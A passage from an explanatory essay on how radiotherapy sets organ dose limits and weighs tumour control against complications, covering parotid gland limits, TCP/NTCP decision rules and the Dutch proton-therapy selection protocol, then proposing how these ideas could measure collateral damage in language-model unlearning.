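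The QUANTEC project (Quantitative Analyses of Normal Tissue Effects in the Clinic) set out to base the limits on measured outcomes. It began with a workshop of 57 invited specialists in 2007 and published its reviews in 2010. The reviews covered 16 organs, according to *QUANTEC review replaces 20-year old guidelines*, from the cancer centre UNC Lineberger. The reviewers found more than 70 papers on lung inflammation alone.

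Some of the 1991 estimates held up better than others. The QUANTEC reviewers judged the 50 Gy limit for the whole brainstem too cautious and raised it to 54 Gy, but their liver limits stayed close to the old ones. There was so little new evidence on the heart that several trials still used limits similar to the 1991 estimates when Emami wrote in 2013. The reviewers also changed which injuries they considered for some organs. The old larynx limit was meant to prevent cartilage death, which had become rare, so they looked at swelling and voice damage instead.

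The dose limits include a judgement about what harm patients should have to accept. Marks and colleagues explain that the doses in the QUANTEC summary correspond to low rates of severe injuries, such as the death of brain tissue, and higher rates of less severe ones, such as erectile dysfunction. The reviewers found no objective way to weigh an injury to one organ against an injury to another.

### The parotid gland limits

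Dry mouth is among the most common lasting effects of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. It makes eating and sleeping harder and leads to tooth decay and infections. Older data suggested that salivary glands could tolerate about 40 Gy. Later measurements showed that most parotid glands that received a mean dose above 26 Gy produced little saliva and did not recover, according to *Differences in Parotid Dosimetry and Expected Normal Tissue Complication Probabilities*.

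For QUANTEC, Deasy and colleagues defined severe dry mouth as a long-term saliva flow below 25% of the patient's original level. They concluded that doctors can usually prevent it by keeping the mean dose below about 20 Gy in one parotid gland or below about 25 Gy in both. They also give a formula for how much of its function a single gland keeps six months after treatment, approximately

$$e^{-0.054\,D},$$

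where $D$ is the mean dose in gray. The gland keeps 58% of its function after 10 Gy, 34% after 20 Gy and 12% after 40 Gy. It reaches 25% at about 26 Gy, close to the limit for both glands. The limit of 20 Gy for a single gland rests on measurements of patients, who usually kept more than a quarter of their saliva flow if either gland had received less than that.

The 25 Gy limit comes from the decision to call a 75% loss severe, a cut-off that Deasy and colleagues describe as arbitrary. In the formula, any dose does some harm, and the gland doesn't change abruptly at 25 Gy. Deasy and colleagues advise planners to keep the dose as low as they can, whether or not they can meet the limit. $TD_{50}$ also depends on how and when the loss is measured. It is generally higher in imaging studies than in studies that collected saliva, and it rises with time as glands recover over about two years.

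Tests of the limits on new patients have been partly encouraging. Lee, Chao and colleagues (2012), in *Normal tissue complication probability model parameter estimation for xerostomia*, followed 31 patients for a year. No patient whose better-protected gland had received less than 25 Gy reported moderate or severe dry mouth, and the researchers concluded that this validated the limits. But their figures imply that only six patients were below 25 Gy, so the true rate in such patients could be as high as 39%. Of the 25 patients above the limit, 19 also did not report moderate or severe dry mouth.

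Beetz, Steenbakkers and colleagues (2013) studied a much larger group of 307 patients in *The QUANTEC criteria for parotid gland dose and their efficacy to prevent moderate to severe patient-rated xerostomia*. After a year, fewer than 20% of the patients who met the limits reported moderate or severe dry mouth, and they did clearly better than the others. But the predicted risk was above 20% for patients over about 70, and for those over about 55 whose mouths had been slightly dry before treatment. The limits were also hard to meet. Among patients treated with intensity-modulated radiotherapy, which varies the strength of the radiation across each beam to shape the dose more closely, only 32% met them. In many of the others, the region that doctors had to treat overlapped the glands.

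Meeting the dose limits doesn't prevent milder harm. In *Parotid gland mean dose as a xerostomia predictor in low-dose domains*, 74% of 153 patients met the limits, yet 67% of all the patients had at least mild dry mouth a year later. Even if every patient who exceeded the limits had dry mouth, more than half of those who met them must have had it too.

In the most recent systematic review, *Dose-volume predictors of post-radiation xerostomia in head and neck cancer*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 51 studies with 10,789 patients. They found moderate-certainty evidence that dry mouth depends on the mean dose to the parotid gland farther from the tumour, but only low- or very-low-certainty evidence for any particular threshold. They couldn't combine the results into one estimate because the studies defined dry mouth differently and measured it at different times. The dose to other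 salivary glands and to the mouth also mattered, so a patient whose treatment plan meets both parotid limits can still have a dry mouth if those areas receive too much radiation.

### How well the predictions hold up

Many models that fit their original patients well predict poorly for patients from other hospitals. Bentzen and colleagues describe a model of lung inflammation fitted to 219 patients at one university. Its developers then applied it to 129 patients from a separate trial and concluded that it "performed poorly". In another comparison, researchers used six published models to predict how many patients in a group of 47 would develop severe lung inflammation. The predictions ranged from 4% to 21%, or about two to ten patients.

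Some models have too many parameters for the number of injuries in the data, so they fit chance features of one group of patients. Hospitals also differ in whom they treat, how they treat them and how they grade injuries. Emami concluded in 2013 that no model predicted injuries accurately enough for widespread clinical use. In 2021, Rancati and colleagues still listed failures on new patients among the field's main problems.

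A model that gets the absolute risk wrong may still help a planner choose between two plans for the same patient, since the error could affect both in the same way. But Bentzen and colleagues warn that giving a drug alongside the radiation may change which plan is safer. They also point out that the wide use of complication models doesn't prove that patients benefit, and they call for randomised trials to find out.

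Differences between patients limit any rule based on dose alone. As Rancati and colleagues write, "dose is not enough". Two people with identical dose distributions can have different risks because of their age, genes or other illnesses. Some limits allow for these differences. For example, the mean dose to the liver should be no more than 30 Gy in most patients, but no more than 28 Gy in those who already have liver disease. Adult limits may not suit children, whose tissues are especially vulnerable during rapid growth.

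Injuries that appear late are easy to undercount. Damage to the nerves that serve the arm can take up to 20 years to appear, so five years of follow-up will miss some of it. Early deaths from cancer can also make the injury rate look too low. Suppose 60 of 100 patients die within two years and four of the other 40 later develop an injury. Dividing by everyone treated gives a rate of 4%, but the rate among those who lived long enough to be at risk is 10%. Marks and colleagues warn against applying limits derived from patients who mostly died early to patients who can expect to live for many years.

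### Limits outside their original setting

Dose limits taken from longer-lived patients can also mislead when doctors apply them to patients with shorter survival. Glioblastoma is a fast-growing brain cancer, and median survival was 14.6 months in the trial that established its standard drug treatment. In *Intracranial dose constraints in IDH-wildtype glioblastoma*, Donnini and Tini (October 2026) traced the limits that doctors use for these patients back to their sources. Many came from patients with other tumours, who usually lived longer.

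For the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, a widely cited dose limit is a D40% of 7.3 Gy across the left and right hippocampi together. Researchers derived it by testing the memory of 18 patients with benign or slow-growing tumours 18 months after treatment. In a later trial of glioblastoma patients, doses above this limit did not significantly predict mental decline, though a mean dose above 30 Gy to the left hippocampus did. That analysis had complete test results for only 81 of 133 patients, so it is weak evidence against the limit.

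The hippocampus matters even when survival is short, because other glioblastoma studies found memory decline within six months. Donnini and Tini therefore advise planners to reduce the dose to the hippocampus on the side away from the tumour where possible without underdosing the target. They would record the 7.3 Gy figure as a benchmark rather than a pass mark.

The meaning of a limit can also change when people copy it between documents. A European consensus document adopted the 7.3 Gy limit but, in the same table, described D40% as the mean dose to 40% of the hippocampi. In the ten-block organ, D40% is 25 Gy but the mean dose to the most heavily irradiated 40% is 40 Gy, so a planner who confused the two would apply a very different limit.

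For the brainstem, Donnini and Tini found four versions of the dose limit in current use. QUANTEC allows 54 Gy to the whole organ and up to 59 Gy to a volume of 1 to 10 millilitres. The European limits are 54 Gy for the interior and 60 Gy for the surface, each measured in the most heavily irradiated 0.03 millilitres. A hospital that sets a maximum of 54 Gy for the whole brainstem follows neither rule, and may be giving part of a tumour too little radiation to meet a limit that was not derived from patient data.

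Donnini and Tini don't know how often such substitutions happen, and their search of the literature was not systematic. They propose no new limits and never accept a poor prognosis as a reason to exceed an established one. They ask planners to apply each limit in the form researchers derived, and to distinguish established limits from tentative goals. When planners reduce the dose to a tumour to protect an organ, they should also record which limit they followed and the size of the reduction. Without such records, researchers can't later find out whether protecting the organ justified the lower dose to the tumour.

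## How radiotherapy weighs tumour control against harm

Dose limits help a planner keep the risk to each organ low, but they don't show how much risk a better chance of cure would justify. To weigh risk against benefit, radiotherapists compare the complication probability with the tumour control probability (TCP), the chance that a given dose controls the tumour. They have proposed several rules for choosing a treatment from these probabilities, and the rules can lead to different doses for the same patient.

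### Two curves and the window between them

TCP rises with dose along an S-shaped curve. Very low doses control almost no tumours and very high doses control almost all of them, so a change in dose matters most in between. Thayer‐Freeman, Washington and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of variation in the α/β of cervical cancer*, use a curve based on the outcomes of 77 patients:

$$\text{TCP} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\gamma\,\frac{D - D_{50}}{D_{50}}\right)$$

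$\Phi$ is the same S-shaped function as in the complication model. $D_{50}$, the dose that controls half of the tumours, is 61 Gy, and the steepness parameter $\gamma$ is 1.1. The formula gives a TCP of 66% at 70 Gy, 80% at 80 Gy, 90% at 90 Gy and 96% at 100 Gy. Raising the dose from 70 to 80 Gy adds about 15 percentage points of control, while raising it from 90 to 100 Gy adds only about 6.

At the middle of the curve, $\gamma$ is the number of percentage points gained for each 1% increase in dose. Scaife, Barnett and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting biological and physical determinants of radiotherapy toxicity to individualize treatment*, put it at 1 to 2 for most tumours. The curve for a complication has the same shape and is often steeper, with a $\gamma$ of 2 to 5. It is about 1 for dry mouth and about 4.2 for spinal cord injury, so small errors in dose matter much more near the cord.

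The complication curve usually lies at higher doses than the TCP curve. The therapeutic window is the range of doses that controls the tumour often enough and injures healthy tissue rarely enough. Scaife and colleagues illustrate it with a dose that controls half of tumours and seriously injures 5% of patients. They consider a 5% risk far too high for the spinal cord, so the width of the window depends partly on what doctors and patients will accept. Doctors can widen the window with drugs that make the tumour more sensitive to radiation, which shifts the TCP curve towards lower doses, but some of these drugs also sensitise healthy tissue. More precise beams also widen the window, by shifting the complication curve towards higher doses.

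### One patient at three doses

Hoffmann, Huizenga and Kaanders (2013), in *Employing the therapeutic operating characteristic (TOC) graph for individualised dose prescription*, calculated the probabilities of tumour control and injury for a typical prostate cancer patient. They started with a plan of 78 Gy in 39 sessions, then raised and lowered the dose per session by 5% and changed nothing else. Tumour control here means no sign of recurrence in blood tests after five years, and injury means late injury of at least moderate severity.

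| Dose per session (Gy) | Total dose (Gy) | Tumour control (%) | Bowel injury (%) | Bladder injury (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 74.1 | 76 | 13 | 13 |
| 2.0 | 78.0 | 83 | 25 | 15 |
| 2.1 | 81.9 | 89 | 44 | 16 |

The first increase adds 7 percentage points of tumour control and 12 of bowel injury. In a large group of similar patients, that is about 1.7 more bowel injuries for each additional tumour controlled. The second increase adds 6 points of control and 19 of bowel injury, or about 3.2 more injuries per additional tumour controlled. Because the percentages are rounded, the true ratios could be from 1.4 to 2.2 for the first increase and from 2.6 to 4.0 for the second, but the second clearly causes more injuries for each additional tumour controlled.

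Changing the number of sessions has a similar effect. With 37 sessions of 2 Gy, tumour control is 78% and the bowel risk is 16%. With 39 sessions, they are 83% and 25%, and with 41, they are 87% and 38%. Going from 37 to 39 sessions therefore adds 1.8 percentage points of bowel risk for each point of tumour control gained, and going from 39 to 41 adds about 3.3.

Whether either increase is worthwhile depends on how much worse the patient considers a recurrence than a bowel injury. A patient who considers it two and a half times as bad should accept the first increase and refuse the second, while one who considers it five times as bad should accept both.

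### Maximising cure without injury

One long-standing rule is to choose the dose that gives the highest chance of controlling the tumour without injuring the patient. Hoffmann and colleagues give the formula for this chance, $P_+$, as

$$P_+ = \text{TCP} - \text{NTCP} + d\,\text{NTCP}(1 - \text{TCP}),$$

where $d$ is the share of patients whose two outcomes are independent. If $d = 1$, tumour control and injury are independent in every patient, and the formula simplifies to

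$$P_+ = \text{TCP} - \text{NTCP} + \text{NTCP} - \text{NTCP}\cdot\text{TCP} = \text{TCP}(1 - \text{NTCP}).$$

This is the chance of control multiplied by the chance of avoiding injury. If $d = 0$, $P_+$ is TCP − NTCP. That would be correct if every injured patient were also cured, for instance because people with sensitive healthy tissue also had sensitive tumours.

Hoffmann and colleagues first applied the rule to a whole population, using a systematic review of prostate cancer patients who had received between 60 and 80 Gy. With $d = 0$, the best dose was 72 Gy, where TCP is 75%, the risk of bowel injury (NTCP) is 12% and $P_+$ is 63%. Below 72 Gy, each extra gray adds more control than injury, and above it each adds more injury than control. With $d = 1$, $P_+$ at 72 Gy is 66% and the best dose is somewhat higher, because one more gray raises TCP and NTCP by the same small amount $s$,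 which increases $\text{TCP}(1-\text{NTCP})$ by $0.88s - 0.75s = 0.13s$.

For the individual patient, $P_+$ with $d = 0$ is 63% at the lowest of the three doses, 58% at the middle one and 45% at the highest. The doses rank in the same order with $d = 1$. A doctor who followed the rule would therefore lower this patient's dose from 78 Gy to 74.1 Gy or less.

$P_+$ is attractive because it recommends a single dose without anyone having to set a limit first. But a patient who is cured and has a bowel injury adds nothing to $P_+$, just like a patient whose cancer comes back. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that neither doctors nor patients rate these two outcomes equally. The outcomes can be weighted differently, but then someone has to choose the weight, and different patients would choose different ones.

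The recommended dose can also depend heavily on an uncertain assumption. Thayer‐Freeman and colleagues used the $d = 1$ version to find the best dose for cervical cancer. Their result depended on α/β, a parameter that describes how strongly a tissue responds to larger doses per session. Doctors usually assume that α/β is 10 Gy, which gave a best dose of 85 Gy and a 74% chance of tumour control without injury. Laboratory studies have reported values from about 1 to 34 Gy, most often around 4.25 Gy. With 4.25 Gy, the best dose rose to 95 Gy and the chance fell to 51%.

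That shift may exaggerate the problem. The laboratory values come from cells in dishes, whereas the original TCP curve came from patients, whose results don't change when a researcher revises a parameter. Still, a planner who saw only "85 Gy" couldn't tell how much the recommendation depended on the assumed value.

### Maximising control within fixed limits

Planners can instead set a maximum risk for each organ and look for the plan with the highest TCP that stays within every limit:

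$$\text{maximise } \text{TCP}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{NTCP}_k(D) \le L_k \text{ for every organ } k$$

Here $D$ is the whole pattern of dose in the body, and $L_k$ is the highest acceptable risk for organ $k$. For the prostate patient, a 25% limit on bowel injury would allow 78 Gy, and a 15% limit would allow 74.1 Gy but not 78 Gy. Doctors have used a version of this rule for lung cancer, raising each patient's dose until the risk reaches the highest tolerable level.

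The rule fits how hospitals already use organ limits, and it can protect patients from catastrophic injuries. Under $P_+$, a large enough gain in tumour control could justify a higher risk of paralysis, which a strict limit on the spinal cord would not allow.

Its weakness is that it accepts any increase in bowel injury that stays below the limit in return for the slightest gain in control, but no gain is large enough to justify exceeding the limit. With a 24% limit, the planner would have to reject the 78 Gy plan, which has a 25% risk, even if a small reduction in injury meant losing many points of control.

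Hoffmann and colleagues tried the rule on the prostate patient. They started from an intensity-modulated plan with an 83% tumour control probability (TCP), a 13% risk of bowel injury and a 14% risk of bladder injury. They set those two risks as upper limits, kept the plan's dose-volume limits, and had software search for a dose pattern with a higher TCP. The new plan raised TCP to 87% with the same predicted risks.

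The software achieved this by making the dose less even. The highest dose in the prostate rose from 81.8 to 97.0 Gy, while the lowest fell slightly. The mean bladder dose fell from 25.1 to 17.7 Gy, but the highest bladder dose rose from 82.4 to 93.8 Gy. The predicted bladder risk stayed at 14% because, in the model, the lower mean dose offset the higher peak. If the model gives too little weight to small, heavily irradiated areas, the real risk has gone up. A planner who maximises tumour control within limits on predicted risk will tend to find plans whose risk the model underestimates.

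### Showing the patient the whole curve

Hoffmann and colleagues want each patient to choose a dose with their doctor. They plot TCP against the complication probability for every dose, which gives a rising curve called the therapeutic operating characteristic (TOC). Researchers proposed the idea in the 1970s but used it to find one best dose for a whole population.

They propose doing this in two steps. First, the patient and doctor use a curve based on earlier patients who had the same kind of treatment to pick an intended dose. A planner then designs a treatment for the patient's own anatomy and draws a new curve by scaling the planned dose up and down. The patient and doctor can use that curve to adjust the dose before treatment starts.

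Some evidence suggests that patients want to help choose their dose. In an earlier trial, doctors offered prostate cancer patients a choice between two doses and explained the likely results of each. 79% of the patients wanted to be involved in the decision, and most gave more weight to quality of life than to tumour control. A hospital that gave everyone the higher dose would have gone against the wishes of many of them.

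The area under the curve measures how well a treatment separates control from injury across all doses. An area of 1 would mean that some dose controls every tumour and injures nobody. If control and injury always rose together, the area would be 0.5. If each tumour and each patient's bowel has its own threshold dose, the area is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour's threshold is lower than a randomly chosen bowel's.

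The area under the curve is a poor guide for choosing a dose because it includes doses that no one would prescribe. If two curves cross, the plan with the larger area could be worse at every dose a patient would accept. Researchers who report areas should also show the curves.

Patients also need accurate predictions to choose well. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that complication models came mostly from older treatments and may be unreliable for the uneven doses of intensity-modulated radiotherapy. They recommend showing the uncertainty with the curve, checking the full dose pattern, and at first allowing only small changes from the usual dose. They demonstrated the method on one patient's anatomy and called for trials to compare predicted with actual outcomes. The graph also becomes hard to read when there are many complications. Hoffmann and colleagues drew a three-dimensional version to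 show bowel and bladder injuries together, but a throat cancer patient may face half a dozen complications.

### Changing the dose or changing the plan

Changing the dose moves a patient along one curve, so more control always comes with more injury, whereas a better plan puts the patient on a different curve. Hoffmann and colleagues compared three plans for the prostate patient. The first was three-dimensional conformal radiotherapy, an older technique that shapes each beam to the outline of the target.

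| Plan | Tumour control (%) | Bowel injury (%) | Bladder injury (%) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional conformal | 83 | 25 | 15 | 0.87 |
| Intensity-modulated | 83 | 13 | 14 | 0.91 |
| Intensity-modulated, with TCP maximised | 87 | 13 | 14 | 0.93 |

The first change of plan cut the risk of bowel injury from 25% to 13% and left tumour control at 83%. Lowering the dose of the conformal plan would have cut the risk by the same amount, but control would have dropped to 76%. The second change raised control to 87% with no predicted increase in injury. Adding two sessions to the conformal plan would also have raised control to 87%, but the risk of bowel injury would have reached 38%. The three curves don't cross, so according to the models the third plan is the best at any dose.

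A TOC curve shows the trade-offs from scaling the dose of one plan, and a different plan might do better at any point on it. To find the best achievable trade-offs, called the Pareto front, the planner would have to design a new plan for each level of acceptable risk. A patient who dislikes every point on a TOC curve may therefore need a new plan rather than a different dose of the old one.

How much tumour control is lost by lowering the dose depends on the starting dose. *De-escalation of head-and-neck cancer radiotherapy* (Duprez, Daisne and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial of treatment to parts of the neck that might contain undetected cancer. Doctors gave 196 patients 34 Gy there and 99 patients 44 Gy. In the lower-dose group, 10.7% of patients needed a feeding tube, compared with 19.2% in the higher-dose group. Cancer returned in the treated area in 4.9% of the lower-dose group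 and 4.3% of the higher-dose group, so the lower dose seems to have reduced tumour control only slightly, as expected on the flat upper part of a TCP curve.

Another trial cut the dose much further, from 60 Gy to between 30 and 36 Gy, in patients who had had surgery for throat cancer caused by a virus. Severe side effects fell from 11% to 3%, but fewer patients were alive without their cancer progressing after two years. Duprez and colleagues report a fall from 97% to 88% in one place and from 98% to 81% in another, and either is a large loss. The cancer spread mostly in patients whose disease was already more advanced. The two groups also received different drugs, so the dose may not explain all of the difference.

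### The Dutch rule for proton therapy

Doctors can also look for a better curve by changing the type of radiation. Protons stop inside the body, so they deliver less dose to the tissue beyond the tumour than X-rays (photons) do. Proton treatment is expensive and few centres offer it, so the Netherlands uses a national rule to decide which head and neck cancer patients should have it. *National Protocol for Model-Based Selection for Proton Therapy* (Langendijk, Hoebers and colleagues, 2021) describes this rule.

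For each patient who might benefit from protons, planners make the best photon plan and the best proton plan at the same prescribed dose. They assume both plans would control the tumour equally well and compare only the predicted complications. In the protocol's first version, these were dry mouth, difficulty swallowing and dependence on a feeding tube, each at six months after treatment. The patient qualifies for protons if they would lower the risk of any one complication by enough percentage points, or the risks of two complications of the same grade by enough in total.

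| Severity of complication | Reduction for one complication (points) | Total reduction for two complications (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 (moderate) or worse | 10 | 15 |
| Grade 3 (severe) or worse | 5 | 7.5 |
| Grade 4 (life-threatening) or worse | 2 | 3 |

In the first version, the risk of moderate or severe dry mouth for a patient with no dry mouth beforehand is

$$\text{NTCP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}, \qquad L = -1.507 + 0.052\,D,$$

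where $D$ is the mean dose to the parotid gland farther from the tumour. If the photon plan gives that gland 25 Gy and the proton plan gives it 15 Gy, the risk falls from 45% to 33%. That is a reduction of 12 points, so the patient qualifies. If the proton plan gives it 18 Gy, the risk falls by only 9 points, and the patient would need a reduction of about 6 more from swallowing.

Planners can use the same formula to avoid making unnecessary proton plans. Even with no dose to the gland, the predicted risk is 18%. If the photon plan gives the gland only 10 Gy, the risk is 27%, so protons could lower it by 9 points at most. There is then no reason to make a proton plan unless the reduction in risk for another complication could reach its threshold.

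Doctors across the country can apply the rule in the same way, and it accounts for symptoms the patient already has. Since the protocol's approval in 2017, Dutch health insurance has paid in full for patients who qualify. Because both plans deliver the same dose to the tumour, nobody has to decide how much risk of side effects such as dry mouth to accept for a better chance of cure.

The protocol still contains judgements about harm. Its single-complication thresholds imply that preventing one severe complication is worth as much as preventing two moderate ones. But the protocol doesn't add reductions across grades, so a patient whose risk would fall by 9 points for a moderate complication and 4 points for a severe one gets photons, even though both reductions are close to their thresholds. The Dutch radiotherapy society approved all the thresholds by agreement among its members, and Langendijk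 and colleagues acknowledge that those for summed reductions were "arbitrarily chosen".

These arbitrary thresholds decide many cases. In *Fast, Automated, Knowledge-Based Treatment Planning for Selecting Patients for Proton Therapy*, Hytönen, Vergeer and colleagues (2022) used software to make both plans for 72 throat cancer patients. Sixteen qualified for protons, nine of them through the summed threshold for moderate complications.

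The share of patients who qualify also depends on the quality of the photon plan. The 16 patients who qualified made up 22% of the group, but 40 patients (56%) qualified when the researchers used an earlier version of their photon planning model, which did less to protect the mouth. A better photon plan was available for the extra 24 patients, so part of their predicted benefit from protons came from poor photon planning. A hospital with weak photon planners could therefore send more patients for protons without being dishonest.

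In the first Dutch experience with the rule, 80 of 227 patients (35%) qualified. Tambas, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *A Decision Support Tool to Optimize Selection of Head and Neck Cancer*, later reported that 106 of 151 (70%) qualified under an updated protocol. These percentages overstate the increase, because only 141 of the first 227 patients had reached the stage of comparing two plans, while all 151 in the later group had. Among patients who reached that stage, the share who qualified rose from 57% to 70%. The protocol had also changed. According to Zhou and colleagues, the newer version has separate models for moderate and severe dry mouth and includes the dose to more of the salivary glands.

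### Whether the predicted benefit appears

All three models in the first protocol came from one hospital in Groningen, and Langendijk and colleagues could test them only on other patients from the same hospital, all of whom had received photons. A lower predicted risk with protons therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that protons will cause fewer complications.

Two randomised trials of throat cancer patients, both published in 2026, had mixed results. *Evolving role of proton therapy in contemporary oncology* (Lebow and Shih, 2026) describes a US trial of 440 patients in which 26.8% of those who received protons became dependent on a feeding tube, compared with 40.2% of those who received photons. Fewer proton patients had difficulty swallowing (31% against 49%) or a dry mouth (33% against 45%). Tumour control was similar. More of the proton group were alive after five years (90.9% against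 81.0%), but survival wasn't the trial's main outcome, and 23% of patients switched treatments after randomisation, largely because of insurance.

A British trial of 205 patients found no such advantage after a year. By then, 2% of each group depended on a feeding tube, and quality-of-life scores were almost identical (78.3 with protons and 77.1 with photons), according to The ASCO Post's *IMPT vs IMRT in Oropharyngeal Cancer*. Severe weight loss was more common with protons (18% against 6%), but the result for weight loss and feeding tubes combined could have been due to chance. Protons did seem to help during treatment and the three months after it, when severe difficulty swallowing affected 12% of the proton group and 24% of the photon group.

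Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring complications at different times. The US figure for feeding tubes covers the first 60 days after treatment began, and the main British results are from a year after treatment. Duprez and colleagues argue that the British trial was bound to underestimate the benefit because it measured complications when few patients still had them. But a patient who cares mainly about permanent harm could reasonably give more weight to the one-year results. The Dutch rule uses predictions of complications at six months, and Langendijk and colleagues accept that it may overstate the long-term benefit if patients later recover.

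Neither trial tested the Dutch rule, because neither chose its patients by predicted benefit. Dutch researchers plan to check the rule by comparing the complications patients have after proton treatment with those the model predicts from the same patients' photon plans. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with made-up data in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*. In their example, the model predicts that 47% of patients would have had swallowing problems after photons, and 25% have them after protons, so the estimated benefit is 22 percentage points.

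That estimate is correct only if the model's predictions still hold for current patients. Meijerink and colleagues give the example of planners who have since learned to spare more healthy tissue with photons, including organs the model leaves out. The old model would then overestimate complications from photons, and protons would appear to prevent injuries that better photon plans already prevent.

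## Whether radiotherapy's rules can be applied to unlearning

Radiotherapists set a separate dose limit for each organ, account for uneven doses within an organ, and use explicit rules to weigh tumour control against injury. Unlearning researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for any of these practices. A developer who wants to borrow them first has to decide what counts as an organ, a dose and an injury in a language model.

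### What corresponds to what

In unlearning, the natural counterpart of an organ at risk is a protected domain, a body of useful knowledge or skill with its own limit on acceptable damage. The counterparts of radiotherapy's other terms follow from that choice.

| Radiotherapy | Unlearning |
|---|---|
| Organ at risk | Protected domain, such as clinical virology |
| Voxel | Test item (a question, or a few questions on one topic) |
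| Dose to a voxel | Score lost on that item |
| Dose-volume histogram (DVH) | Distribution of score losses |
| Equivalent uniform dose (gEUD) | Power mean of the losses |
| Complication | Loss beyond the domain's stated limit |
| Complication probability (NTCP) | Share of unlearning runs that breach the limit |
| Tumour control probability (TCP) | Removal strength, or the share of runs that reach a removal target |

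A DVH for clinical virology would show, for each number of points, the share of topics that lost at least that many.

Some of these matches are loose. Radiotherapists have to learn from patients how much injury a given dose causes. A score loss, by contrast, is already an effect of unlearning, and a "complication" is a loss that exceeds a set limit. A developer therefore doesn't need a fitted model to tell whether a complication has happened, but the answer depends on where someone chose to set the limit.

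The probabilities differ too. An NTCP of 12% means that about 12 in every 100 similar patients will be injured, but a company releases one model, which breaches the limit for all its users or for none. The company can also test the model before release and discard it if it breaches the limit, whereas a doctor can't undo a treatment. The share of runs that breach the limit is therefore most useful earlier, when the company is choosing a method and its settings.

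Researchers can easily underestimate that share. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, then unlearned a class of images from each. SSD, one of the methods they tested, always gives the same result from the same trained model, so repeated runs on one classifier would have made it look perfectly reliable. But after SSD, accuracy on the images meant to be retained had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points across classifiers. A developer with a single model needs to know only how much results vary for that model, but researchers who recommend a method to others should test it on several models.

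Searches in December 2026 found no unlearning papers that use complication probabilities, organs at risk, or a therapeutic window or index. The searches did not include the terms gEUD or DVH, so they could have missed a paper that uses only those.

The closest method they found is in *FROC* (Goh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). A developer sets the highest tolerable risk score and the share of text samples that may exceed it, and the system lists the settings that stay within these limits. This resembles a limit on NTCP. But the risk score adds a penalty for forgetting too little to a penalty for losing useful performance, with equal weights in the experiments, so a developer can't tell from the score which of the two went wrong. The penalty for lost performance also compares each setting with the best setting tested instead of with the original model. If every setting does serious damage, the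 least damaging one still gets the lowest possible penalty.

### Even and concentrated damage

Of all the entries in the table, the power mean is the easiest to try out. For losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ on $n$ subjects of equal weight, it is

$$M_a = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i^{\,a}\right)^{1/a}.$$

Take two invented models tested on MMLU's 57 subjects. One loses 1 point in every subject. The other loses 28.5 points in two subjects and nothing in the remaining 55. Both lose 1 point on average. At exponent 4, the evenly damaged model still scores 1, while the other scores

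$$\left(\frac{2}{57}\times 28.5^4\right)^{1/4} \approx 12.3.$$

| Exponent $a$ | 1 point lost in all 57 subjects | 28.5 points lost in two subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 18.7 |

The power mean therefore catches the kind of damage that RMU did to virology and computer security, which the MMLU average almost concealed.

How alarming the second model looks depends on the exponent. Radiotherapists fit their exponents to data on injuries in patients, but nobody has comparable data for language models. The comparison between the rope and the chain is some guidance. If people ask separate questions, each wrong answer does its own harm, and an exponent near 1 is reasonable. If a task needs many facts at once, a concentrated loss can be much worse than the same average loss spread evenly. Suppose a clinical plan depends on ten facts. A model that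 gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, will get the whole plan right 35% of the time. A model that always gets nine right and always gets the tenth wrong will never get the whole plan right, although its average loss is the same.

Treating the whole of MMLU as one organ also goes against radiotherapy practice. Planners compute a gEUD within each organ and give each organ its own limit, so that a healthy liver can't offset a damaged spinal cord. A developer would do better to compute $M_a$ over the topics within each field, such as clinical virology or network security, and give each field its own limit.

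Unlike a radiation dose, a score loss can be negative, because unlearning sometimes improves a score. With an exponent of 4, a 10-point gain would count as much as a 10-point loss. Counting gains as zero solves this but makes the measure more sensitive to noise. Suppose unlearning did no damage and chance alone shifted each subject's score, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is plausible for subjects with 100 to 200 questions. $M_4$ would be about 3, three times its value for the model that actually lost a point in every subject. An evaluator therefore needs larger tests for a high exponent than for a plain average, and should calculate the value that noise alone would produce.

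### Three checkpoints, three choices

Suppose a developer saves the model at an early, a middle and a late point in unlearning, and repeats the procedure enough times to estimate how often each checkpoint breaches the limit for clinical virology. These figures are also invented.

| Checkpoint | Removal strength (%) | Breach probability (%) | Removal × (1 − breach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 5 | 0.67 |
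| Middle | 85 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Late | 95 | 40 | 0.57 |

The middle checkpoint scores highest when we multiply removal by the chance of avoiding a breach. This product has the same form as $P_+$, the chance of tumour control without injury, which *Calculating normal tissue complication probabilities and probabilities of complication-free tumour control* (2018) calculates from models of growing and dying cells. A 10% limit on breach probability leaves only the early checkpoint.

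A developer could also decide how much breach risk to accept for each point of removal. Going from the early to the middle checkpoint adds 15 points of removal and 7 points of breach risk, or 0.47 points of risk per point of removal. Going from the middle to the late one adds 10 points of removal and 28 of risk, or 2.8 per point. A developer who would accept more than 2.8 points of risk per point of removal should pick the late checkpoint, and one who would accept less than 0.47 should pick the early one.

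The product has an exchange rate built in, although it seems to avoid this choice. Near the middle checkpoint, one more point of removal offsets about $0.88/0.85 = 1.04$ points of breach risk. A breach also cancels the whole benefit of removal, just as $P_+$ excludes patients who are cured but injured. That is hard to defend when the breach is the loss of a virology topic and the benefit is that a pathogen becomes harder to obtain.

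Every checkpoint is the best choice under some defensible rule, so a developer who sees the results first can choose the one they prefer and then find a rule to justify it. The developer should therefore declare the rule, including its limit or exchange rate, before seeing any results.

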